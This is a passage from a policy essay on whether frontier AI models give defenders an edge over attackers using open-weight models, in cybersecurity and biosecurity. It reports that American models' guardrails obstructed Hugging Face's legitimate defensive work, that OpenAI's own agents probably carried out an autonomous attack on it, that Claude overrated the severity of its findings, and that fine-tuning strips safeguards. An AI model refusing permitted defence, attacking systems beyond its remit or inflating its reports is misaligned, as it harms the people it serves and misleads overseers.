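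Kimi K3 is far behind the strongest models, but it has already crossed a harm threshold for small, weakly defended networks. The institutes concluded that it can attack them on its own once somebody gives it access. It completed the whole attack on the simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest models did so in six or seven. If its true success rate were 10%, an attacker who tried ten small, weakly defended networks would have a 65% chance of succeeding against at least one.

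### How a short lag can hide a large gap

A lag in months can be converted into a gap in capability if one knows how fast the frontier is moving. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every d months, a model that is m months behind can complete tasks shorter by a factor of

2^(m/d)

Lyptus Research, a company that studies AI safety, estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models could handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. It also estimated that open models were about 5.7 months behind the best closed models, which means they could handle tasks about half as long.

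Faster progress makes the same lag more important:

| Lag | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4-fold gap | 1.8-fold gap | 2.5-fold gap |
| 7 months | 1.8-fold gap | 2.8-fold gap | 5-fold gap |
| 10 months | 2.4-fold gap | 4.4-fold gap | 10-fold gap |

The first two doubling times are AISI's own estimates for cyber tasks, from November 2025 and February 2026, as Help Net Security reports. The third is hypothetical, but two models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, have since performed well above the 4.7-month trend. If progress had sped up to a doubling every three months, a seven-month lag would mean a larger gap in ability than a ten-month lag did before. The fall in AISI's measured lag therefore doesn't prove that open-weight models have caught up.

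Progress also comes in jumps, which the formula smooths out. Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", the simulated network test, in six of ten attempts. GLM-5.2, released in June, reached step 11 on average. Its score on short tasks put it only four months behind, but that made it level with models from February, before the jump. AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would make the same jump on a similar schedule.

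The result also depends on spending. When Lyptus let GPT-5.3 Codex process ten million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) instead of two million, the length of task it could complete rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, a bigger change than the twofold gap between open and closed models. A small group could therefore offset some of its disadvantage by running a weaker model for longer, which it could often afford. AISI estimated that one attempt at a simulated attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker could thus make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude, although repetition helps little if the model always gets stuck at the same step. Well-funded defenders can also buy more computation.

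A percentage score can make the gap look small again. In November 2026 the testing company Vals compared an open-weight DeepSeek model with Daybreak, a cyber model that OpenAI offers only to trusted partners. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a Russian news report, gives average scores on two simulated networks of 73% for DeepSeek and 81% for Daybreak. This is a second-hand account of two tests, and a score capped at 100% doesn't measure how much better Daybreak could do on a harder target. But if most real networks are no harder than these, the two models are almost equally dangerous to them.

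Whether the present lag lasts depends largely on a few companies. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek publish models that a small group could not afford to train. As long as they continue, a group with almost no money for training stays only months behind. If they stopped, small groups could keep using the models they had already downloaded, but would have to train or steal anything better. Those that trained their own on a fixed budget would fall further behind the best systems over time.

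## The test in cybersecurity

The relative view had its first large trial in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI both had models that were better at hacking than anything a small developer could download, and both reserved their least restricted versions for selected defenders. This gave defenders a chance to show how much having better models helps them.

### Defenders get the strongest models first

Project Glasswing began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. It invited roughly 40 organisations to use the model, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, CrowdStrike and Google, as IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026) reports. Anthropic explained in its 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that nobody, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. It also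 expected many other companies to develop equally capable models soon. If one of them released its model without good safeguards, almost anyone could exploit flawed software cheaply, so Anthropic wanted to give the most important defenders an advantage in the meantime.

OpenAI's Daybreak program, launched in May, has the same aim. The Hacker News (2026) describes three levels of access. Ordinary customers get GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Defenders OpenAI has verified get a version for work on systems they have permission to test. Specialists who look for weaknesses by attacking a system with its owner's consent get a more permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

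AISI tested Mythos Preview, the model these defenders had received, mainly on "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a company network. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. It got through an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The later version also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before.

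Chance could easily explain a difference between three and six successes in ten attempts, so these results do not rank the models precisely. They do show that selected defenders had early access to a model unusually capable of attacking networks. Any exclusive advantage was brief, because by May GPT-5.5, which ordinary customers could use with safeguards, had matched the first Mythos result. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the test could not show whether a defender with Mythos would have stopped an attacker with a weaker model.

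Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and complained that Anthropic withheld the data behind its claims. AISI's results are independent evidence that Mythos was better at carrying out attacks, but they don't show whether it was better at finding unknown flaws in source code, the main job Glasswing's partners gave it.

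### From finding a flaw to installing a patch

Organisations that scanned their own software found many flaws. Using Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Together, the partners reported over 10,000 serious flaws within about a month, though Anthropic did not say how many they had fixed in total.

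The record for open-source software, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers, is more detailed and less encouraging. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Outside security firms checked some of the results, and either the firms or Anthropic then reported flaws to the projects' maintainers. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded how many reports and patches there were in May, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated its dashboard.

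| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers have patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patches that users have installed | No count | No count |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. It grew because Anthropic and its partners reported roughly 650 flaws a month while maintainers patched about 100. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if no new reports arrived.

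The true backlog of dangerous flaws is smaller than that. Anthropic probably misses some patches, because maintainers can fix a flaw without announcing it. Many reports also concern minor problems, and some concern no real problem. The outside firms confirmed 94% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers will not fix. Reports that no outside firm had checked fared much worse at curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) says that the curl project rejected 19 of 34 such reports, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess nine. Curl may be an unusually hard case, because other AI tools had already searched its code.

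The model also overstates the severity of its findings. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

Patrick Garrity, who wrote both analyses for VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws, considers Glasswing a failure so far. He counted 217 fixes in the public ledger where Anthropic lists individual findings, 15 more than in September. The ledger seems to understate progress, since Anthropic's dashboard reported 421 patches in September and 629 in November, an increase of 208. Garrity also compares fixes with all 37,966 possible flaws, most of which no outside firm has examined. His criticism is too harsh on both points, but even the dashboard shows maintainers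 falling further behind.

People are the main constraint. Anthropic says a serious bug takes two weeks to patch on average, and that several maintainers asked it to slow down because they could not design patches fast enough. In October the company said it still lacked the staff to check its own findings, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic responded with a scanner that maintainers can run themselves, which shifts the checking to them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) also describes patching as the new bottleneck. It cites research showing that in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of a year's new code. OpenAI now pays security researchers to check findings and prepare patches for such projects. A five-day trial produced hundreds of possible issues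 and dozens of finished patches.

Companies with staff and control over their own code fix flaws much faster than volunteer projects. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Opus 4.7, a publicly available model weaker than Mythos. OpenAI says reviewers have marked more than 70,000 findings from its scanner as fixed, and that the count based on automatic checks is above 500,000. The companies published these counts themselves, and OpenAI's does not separate out the serious findings. Even so, the contrast with volunteer projects suggests that a better model speeds up repair only where somebody has time to act on what it finds.

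### Patches that nobody installs

A patch protects only the computers that have installed it. Anthropic warns that its count of patched flaws doesn't mean users have widely installed the patches. The best evidence on installation comes from Verizon's annual study of data breaches, and it predates Glasswing. The study covers flaws that a US government catalogue lists because attackers are known to exploit them, so organisations have the strongest reason to fix them. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*, more than 13,000 organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fully fix one rose from 32 to 43 days.

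The median number of catalogued flaws that each organisation had to patch also rose, from 11 to 16. Multiplying those medians by the shares fixed gives about four flaws fixed per organisation in both years. The calculation is crude because it combines a median with an overall share, but it fits the idea that organisations can install only so many patches in a year.

If that is right, better flaw-finding could make the problem worse for a while. After Glasswing began, the security company Palo Alto Networks put over five times as many patches as usual into one release, and Microsoft expected its own releases to keep growing. In a strategy guide quoted by IT Brew, the Cloud Security Alliance predicted that the number of patches would overwhelm security teams. It expected attackers to gain more than defenders at first, because organisations had designed their patching for a slower pace.

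The timing condition from the case for preparing will be met for some flaws and not others. If maintainers take two weeks to write a patch and a typical organisation takes 43 days to install it, the total is about two months, well within the four to seven months by which open-weight models trail in cyber skills. But this assumes that someone confirms and reports the flaw at once, a maintainer patches it without delay, and a competent organisation then installs the patch. Seven months after Glasswing began, outside firms had yet to review over 31,000 possible flaws, and almost 4,500 reported ones had no known patch. By most estimates of the lag, the defenders' head start on those flaws had ended or nearly ended, although open-weight models were still well behind Mythos on hard attacks in July.

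Both companies have tried to reach more defenders. Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in June. In August, OpenAI expanded a scheme in which security firms build its models into products that other organisations already use (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). OpenAI has also committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers.

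These measures help more with access than with installing patches. Jessica Ji, a researcher at Georgetown University, said in IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings* that many operators of critical infrastructure find patching extremely difficult. She said it was an open question how much organisations with few resources would benefit. For example, a free scan that finds more flaws in a water utility's pumps is of little use if the utility cannot take them offline for an update.

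Some uses of a strong model avoid this problem because they don't need a patch. One bank in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to help detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account. Anthropic also recommends older protections that work even when a patch arrives late, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping detailed activity logs.

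### What cheap models can find

Two security companies soon asked whether attackers needed a model like Mythos. Anthropic's announcement had featured a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system, that let an outsider take complete control of some machines. Mythos had found the flaw and built a working attack without human help.

AISLE, which sells an AI system that finds and repairs flaws, gave the same flaw to eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight. According to Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, the company cut out the one function that contained the flaw, explained how the surrounding program used it and asked each model to look for security problems. All eight found the flaw. The smallest uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens. A subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, was much harder. Only one model gave the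 full explanation, and another labeled the code robust.

AISLE also tested six of the models three times each on FreeBSD's repaired function, which was safe. One model answered correctly every time, but three called the function vulnerable every time, and 12 of the 18 answers were wrong. The perfect score on the original function therefore partly reflects a tendency to report flaws even in safe code.

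False alarms matter much more when nobody knows where the flaw is. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, and a model flags every flawed function but also 5% of the sound ones. Only ten of its roughly 510 warnings are real. If it flagged two-thirds of the sound functions, the error rate in AISLE's test, it would produce about 6,670 warnings. The two-thirds rate is probably too high for ordinary code, because the repaired function in that test closely resembled the flawed one. But even at the lower rate, an expert or a better model still has to sort the real flaws from the false alarms.

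Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) gave the models less help. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tested three leading commercial models and two that it classes as open-source. Each model made eight attempts at the FreeBSD flaw and eight at the OpenBSD one. When the models received a whole file, none gave a completely correct answer. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, named the right FreeBSD function in seven of eight attempts, but only after blaming something else.

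The models did much better when Semgrep showed them only the flawed function. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified the FreeBSD problem and part of its cause in all eight attempts, and Qwen 3.6-plus, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did so in six. Semgrep concludes that models find these flaws reliably only when given a precise description of the flaw. Its own scores are less discouraging, because the strict marking scheme gave partial credit to answers that omitted a detail but would still show an engineer exactly which function to examine.

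The two tests are consistent with each other. Cheap models can often recognise a flaw once someone has narrowed the search to the right function, but even the best public models of early 2026 struggled when the search was wider. Neither company had a model build and run an attack. AISLE did ask its models how someone might exploit the flaw. Fort found much of their reasoning sound, but none of the models came up with the method Mythos had used, and he says the experiments don't show that open models can find a flaw and turn it into an attack unaided.

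Both tests probably underestimate what a determined group could do, because neither let the models use tools or run the code to check their guesses. The companies also have a commercial interest in their conclusions, since each sells what it recommends. AISLE argues that the system around a model matters more than the model, and Semgrep found that filtering the code with conventional software first improves the results.

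### The defender's access and the attacker's patience

The owner of a program has advantages over someone who attacks it. Before anyone uses the program, the owner can search all the source code and test suspected flaws on a spare copy. A flaw that the owner removes at this stage needs no patch and puts nobody at risk. AISLE's system already checks proposed changes to curl and to OpenSSL, an encryption library, before they reach users. Owners can also use cheap models, and Fort argues that many adequate models searching everywhere will find more flaws than one brilliant model that has to guess where to look.

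These advantages apply mainly to new code with an active owner. An attacker who needs only one way in can ignore well-maintained software and look for older software. As the example of 100 flaws showed, fixing most flaws can still leave such an attacker with a good chance of getting in.

Attackers can also learn from defenders' patches, because anyone can compare an open-source program before and after a patch and see which function changed. Knowing which function to examine is the help that weak models needed in the AISLE and Semgrep tests. A small group with an outdated system may therefore be poor at discovering new flaws but still effective against organisations that have not installed published patches.

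Software companies try to limit this danger by keeping details private for a while. By convention, a researcher discloses a flaw 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after the patch if that comes sooner. The delay gives users time to update, but people can still learn about the flaw from the patch itself.

A simple model shows why speed matters here. Suppose half of the remaining users install a patch in every period of *h* days. The share still exposed *t* days after the patch comes out is

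U = 2^(−t/h)

The table gives illustrative figures for the share of users still exposed when attackers work out how to exploit the flaw.

| Half of users install within | Attackers need 30 days | Attackers need 7 days | Attackers need 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 days | 62% | 89% | 98% |
| 14 days | 23% | 71% | 95% |
| 2 days | Almost none | 9% | 71% |

If attackers need a month, cutting the installation time from 43 days to 14 protects many more people. If a cheap model lets them do the same work in a day, that cut barely helps, and only nearly automatic updates make much difference. The defender's stronger model isn't in the formula, though it could shorten *h* somewhat by writing patches that operators trust enough to install without long testing.

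The model assumes that the attacker can exploit the flaw once a patch has revealed it, which is often untrue. Kimi K3, for example, never gained full control in the British and American tests on known Chrome flaws. A small group's AI system may still be too weak to attack the best-defended programs even when the flaw's location is known. But simpler flaws in less carefully built software take less skill to exploit, and many organisations that run such software are slow to update it.

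### What recorded attacks show

Defenders can find a flaw first and still fail to prevent harm, as happened with Ghost, a program for publishing blogs and newsletters. Anthropic's dashboard lists the Ghost flaw among those its models found and rates it critical. Ghost's developers released a patch in February 2026. SecurityWeek's *Ghost CMS Vulnerability Exploited to Hack Over 700 Websites* reports that the Chinese security company Qianxin began seeing compromised sites in early May, about 11 weeks after the patch. Attackers had altered articles on more than 700 unpatched sites to try to infect visitors. The victims included Harvard, Oxford and the search company DuckDuckGo, though nearly half of the sites were personal blogs or other independent sites.

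One of the attackers' files is dated the day the developers announced the patch, which suggests that the attackers began preparing at once. Qianxin warned many of the victims, but the vast majority did not reply. The report does not show whether the attackers used AI. The victims could have protected themselves without Mythos by installing an update that was more than two months old.

Over 100,000 websites use Ghost, so fewer than 1% were known victims. The patch may have protected most of the others, or the attackers may not have reached them. Either way, the case supports the relative view for sites that updated and counts against it for those that didn't.

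VulnCheck has found only one other flaw credited to Anthropic that attackers have exploited, out of 442 that it tracks. Garrity takes this as a sign that the flaws are less dangerous than Anthropic implied. It could equally mean that defenders fixed the important ones in time, which was the purpose of the project. The count also covers only flaws with a public record, and Anthropic has published details of only a small part of what it found. The count therefore doesn't yet show whether the defense worked or the threat was exaggerated.

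Attackers have also used models that trail the frontier. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, investigated an attacker who ran a DeepSeek model as an autonomous operator. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* describes one automated session on 5 May 2026. The attacker had also tried several other Chinese models and made limited use of Western ones, including Claude Code. Because DeepSeek's main models are open-weight, the attacker could have run one elsewhere even if their account had been closed.

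It is less clear how much the AI contributed. The attacker tried to exploit one Windows flaw by hand, and for a flaw in a Palo Alto Networks product copied a test program without running it. Unit 42 mentions successful campaigns but could not verify whether one of the other AI tools had played a part in them. The flaws that Infosecurity Magazine lists already had public identifiers, so the attacker was not relying on secret discoveries. This fits the AISLE and Semgrep tests, which suggest that a weaker model works best on problems somebody else has already located.

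These few cases are not a fair sample, because investigators learn about careless attackers more easily than careful ones. But Verizon's larger record is consistent with them. Among more than 22,000 breaches in the year to October 2025, attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of the cases where investigators knew the entry point, up from 20% a year earlier. Many victims lacked the protection of ordinary maintenance, as organisations in the same period did not completely fix most of the flaws in the government's catalogue.

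Lack of access to frontier tools has hindered a defender in at least one case. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, came under a fully autonomous cyberattack in July 2026. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reports that the guardrails on American models obstructed the company's defensive work, so it turned to a Chinese open model. OpenAI, which is not a small developer, said in an August report that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, but Hugging Face would have had the same problem with any attacker. Analysing an attack can look much like preparing one, so a defender whose model refuses to help with either is worse equipped than an attacker whose model has no such guardrails.

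Programs such as Daybreak verify defenders in advance to avoid such refusals. This helps an organisation only if it applies before the attack begins, and small organisations that neglect their updates are probably the least likely to apply.

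## The test in biology

A software supplier can send a finished patch to millions of computers overnight, but protecting people from a new disease takes much longer. Defenders have to design a vaccine or drug, show that it is safe and effective, manufacture it and give it to people one at a time, while those who are already ill infect others. A better AI system elsewhere doesn't remove these steps, so biology is the strongest case for the absolute view.

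The absolute view also requires that AI systems can enable a small group to cause mass harm, and the evidence for that is much less clear.

### From design to protection

After Covid-19, governments and health organisations adopted the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have vaccines, treatments and tests ready within 100 days of a new pandemic threat. Designing a vaccine is already quick. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in 36 hours, according to *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development. American regulators authorised the vaccine about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, so an AI system that designed it instantly would have saved less than half of 1% of that time.

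The target faced a hard test in 2026, when the Democratic Republic of the Congo had a natural outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the virus behind most Ebola epidemics. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency in mid-May. On day 100, two vaccines designed for the virus had reached only phase 1 trials, which mainly check safety in a small number of people. CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) reports that on 30 November, day 197, researchers began testing whether one of them prevents the disease. By then the country had confirmed over 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths, and no vaccine against the virus had been approved.

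The table compares these delays with the figures for software.

| Step | Software patch | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Design | About two weeks for a serious flaw | 36 hours (Moderna, Covid-19) |
| Production | Copying is immediate | Two weeks for trial doses, once materials had arrived (Bundibugyo) |
| Testing | On a spare copy of the system | 12 weeks to the first volunteer, 197 days to the first test of efficacy (Bundibugyo) |
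| Delivery | Median of 43 days to fix a known exploited flaw fully | No approved vaccine to deliver after 197 days (Bundibugyo) |

Most of the time spent developing a vaccine goes to steps that a stronger model can't do. CEPI says laboratories already had useful samples from Ebola survivors but lost time over cross-border agreements and transport. Capacity for animal tests was limited at first. By late August, donors had paid $333 million of the $518 million that the response plan called for. An efficacy trial also has to run until enough people have been exposed to the virus for researchers to tell whether the vaccine works.

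Part of the delay is because the outbreak is in a remote region with armed conflict, and because few companies had a reason to invest in such a rare disease. A pandemic that threatened rich countries would attract far more money, as Covid-19 did, but the first Covid-19 vaccines still took most of a year. In January, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) called the target "not yet achievable in many areas". Governments had cut their budgets, and the United States had closed a programme for new vaccines and a group of research centres for antiviral drugs.

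Delay is harmful because infections multiply. Suppose cases double every 30 days. Over 197 days, they would grow about 95-fold. An instant design would let protection start a day and a half earlier, which would lower the final number of cases by about 3%. Shortening trials and paperwork so that protection starts 60 days earlier would lower it by three-quarters.

Biology also changes the timing condition. Defenders can use the lag to find and fix flaws in software, but they can't make a matched vaccine for a pathogen nobody has seen yet. They have to wait until it appears, and people are exposed for as long as it takes to protect them, however long the lag was.

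Defenders can still use the lag to prepare for known pathogens and their relatives. CEPI recommends studying whole families of viruses, because nobody knows which member will cause the next outbreak. Bundibugyo researchers could use vaccine designs and samples from earlier work on related viruses, though they had no substantial data on Bundibugyo vaccines made with the fastest methods.

### Defenses that don't depend on a vaccine

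The best reply for the relative view is that society can block an attack without making a vaccine in time. Some defenses work against almost any airborne pathogen, including one that nobody has identified. Respirators and air filters catch the particles that carry it. Far-UVC lamps emit ultraviolet light that disables microbes in the air and appears to be much safer for skin and eyes than light from older germicidal lamps.

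These need factories, stockpiles, money for buildings and standards for what owners should install, not a stronger model. Hospitals and specialised laboratories already use respirators and filtered air, but most schools, offices and buses have nothing comparable, and far-UVC is still uncommon.

Partial coverage may not be enough. Let R₀ be the number of people each patient infects when there is no protection, and let *c* be the share of infections that would happen in places with clean air. If clean air cuts infections there to a quarter, which is Buterin's rough estimate, each patient infects

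R = R₀ × (1 − 0.75c)

An outbreak grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

| Share of infections in protected places | R₀ = 2 | R₀ = 3 | R₀ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

If each patient would otherwise infect three people, protecting half of the places only slows the outbreak, but protecting about 90% of them stops it. This resembles Garfinkel and Dafoe's finding that defense can become effective late, once few gaps remain. Defenders against infection also have an advantage over defenders of computers, because they can end an outbreak without protecting everyone.

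Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences and verify the customer. This limits access to materials, as the scarcity of plutonium does for nuclear weapons. A supplier that skips the checks weakens that barrier, but cheaper computing doesn't.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a DNA screening policy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, describes it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Researchers who receive federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Desktop machines that print DNA will have to block any job that a verified screening program hasn't authorised. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

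The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A group planning an attack is unlikely to depend on a federal grant, so it could look for a supplier that serves only private customers and doesn't screen, much as a hacker looks for an organisation that hasn't installed security patches.

Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening beyond federal grantees. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter supporting such a law, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and by leaders of American DNA manufacturers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) discusses parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American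 rules to keep their American customers.

Screening therefore depends mainly on law. A better model would help with one part of it, recognising dangerous AI-designed sequences that resemble nothing on the list. NTI wants the US government to test screening programs against such sequences.

**Early detection.** Laboratories can sequence genetic material from patients or sewage and look for unfamiliar organisms that are becoming more common. AI may help with the analysis. Homeland Security Newswire lists a report on the company Radical Numerics, which says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection. But somebody has to pay for collecting samples and running laboratories, and the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat still considers limited early detection a persistent global weakness.

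According to CEPI, the time between the estimated first case and the report to WHO fell from three months in the 2014–2016 Ebola epidemic to one month for Covid-19 and less than two weeks for Bundibugyo. But an early warning helps only if somebody can act on it. Yeni Şafak's *Two Ebola vaccine candidates to begin phase 2 trials in DRC* reports that there were still 400 to 500 new infections a week six months into the Bundibugyo outbreak. Health workers had not been monitoring many of the patients, according to WFTV's *Testing of Ebola vaccine begins in Congo* (2026), and attacks on those workers made the job harder.

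**Countermeasures designed by AI** are the only defense that depends mainly on having strong models. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat says that AI is improving the choice of vaccine targets and the search for new uses of existing drugs, but warns that similar tools could make it easier to create or modify pathogens. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to develop medicines and prevent misuse, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

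These tools mostly speed up design, which is already the quickest step. They might also save time later by picking candidates that are less likely to fail in trials. But researchers would still have to give a vaccine to people and wait to see whether it works.

In biology, having a better model than the attacker gives defenders little protection by itself. Even without such a model, society can build most of the defenses that could stop an attack, as Toner proposes for the adaptation buffer. Most of these defenses were incomplete in 2026.

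### What novices could do with AI

All this matters only if AI can help a small group make a biological weapon. The best public experiment on the question is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. The participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

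The study randomly assigned 77 of the 153 participants to have access to the internet and to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone attempted five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus from its known genetic sequence. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group each person belonged to.

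Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome. This difference could easily be due to chance. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

So few people in either group succeeded that the trial could have missed a real benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore ran an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks. It suggests that AI raises a novice's success on a typical task of this kind 1.42-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.62 (more than a doubling). People with AI also got further through the work, with higher completion rates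 at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

For the absolute view, the level of success matters as well as the difference between the groups. Five novices completed the core tasks with only the internet to help them. But the researchers had given them a fully equipped laboratory, supplied the materials and simplified some of the work. Participants also did the tasks separately rather than as one project, so none of them showed that they could have carried out such a project alone.

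The trial also couldn't measure whether AI leads more people to try, because all its participants were paid volunteers. In the earlier calculation about many holders, multiplying each person's chance of success by 1.4 adds much less risk than multiplying the number of people who try by 100.

### Newer models

The models in the trial were out of date by the time the results appeared. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of the nonprofit SecureBio and RAND, reviews the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models to see where the work went wrong. It looks closely at one planning decision that needed no manual skill.

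The original study had counted 56 people in the AI group as making the right choice, but many of them had requested several options and then used a wrong one. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. Poor advice from the models and a lack of practical skill were therefore both reasons for the low success rate. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

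If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because those who planned well may also have been better at laboratory work. It also covers only one of the three core tasks. A better model might have doubled success on that task and still left most novices unable to finish the whole sequence.

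Nobody seems to have published a similar trial of 2026 models, so the main evidence about them comes from their developers. In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In it, Anthropic treats its models as having reached its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not its higher threshold for novel ones. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

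Anthropic's assessment doesn't contradict the trial, because it concerns newer models and because a well-resourced attacker can hire people with the skills the novices lacked. Companies also use such thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, so a cautious company may treat a model as dangerous before anyone has shown that an attack would succeed. Together, the assessment and the trial suggest that in 2026 the best models could help skilled people with known weapons, though it is still unknown how much they help a novice.

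If the best models had crossed the threshold for known weapons by June 2026, and open-weight models trail them by two to eight months in biology, as they do in most other measurements, anyone could download a model with the same ability by February 2027 at the latest. The new American screening policy would not take full effect for another eight months.

### Specialised models

Even that estimate could be too reassuring, because researchers measured the lag on general-purpose models and on cyber skills. Some biological models learn from genetic sequences or protein structures instead of ordinary text, and can be much smaller than general-purpose models. Hindustan Times reports that a relatively lightweight one, trained further on detailed biological data, can design new bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Stanford University and the Arc Institute used such models to write complete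 genomes, and 16 of the designs produced working viruses that killed *E. coli*.

A small developer therefore needs much less money to compete in this field than in general-purpose AI. The leader's advantage in compute, which reached 80,000-fold in the earlier worked example, also matters less if modest compute is enough. If a university group builds the best model of this kind and publishes it at once, there is no lag.

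These models also cannot refuse requests that look malicious, as chatbots can, because they only complete genetic sequences and cannot detect what a user intends. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, concludes that most of the protection has to come from outside the model, and recommends controlling who gets access, monitoring use and leaving some data on dangerous pathogens out of training.

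Publishing a model's parameters weakens all of these measures. Researchers have shown that fine-tuning can strip the safeguards from open-weight models and recover hazardous information. A newer technique alters a genomic model's parameters so that standard fine-tuning recovers less of what its developers wanted to restrict, but it does not rule out recovery.

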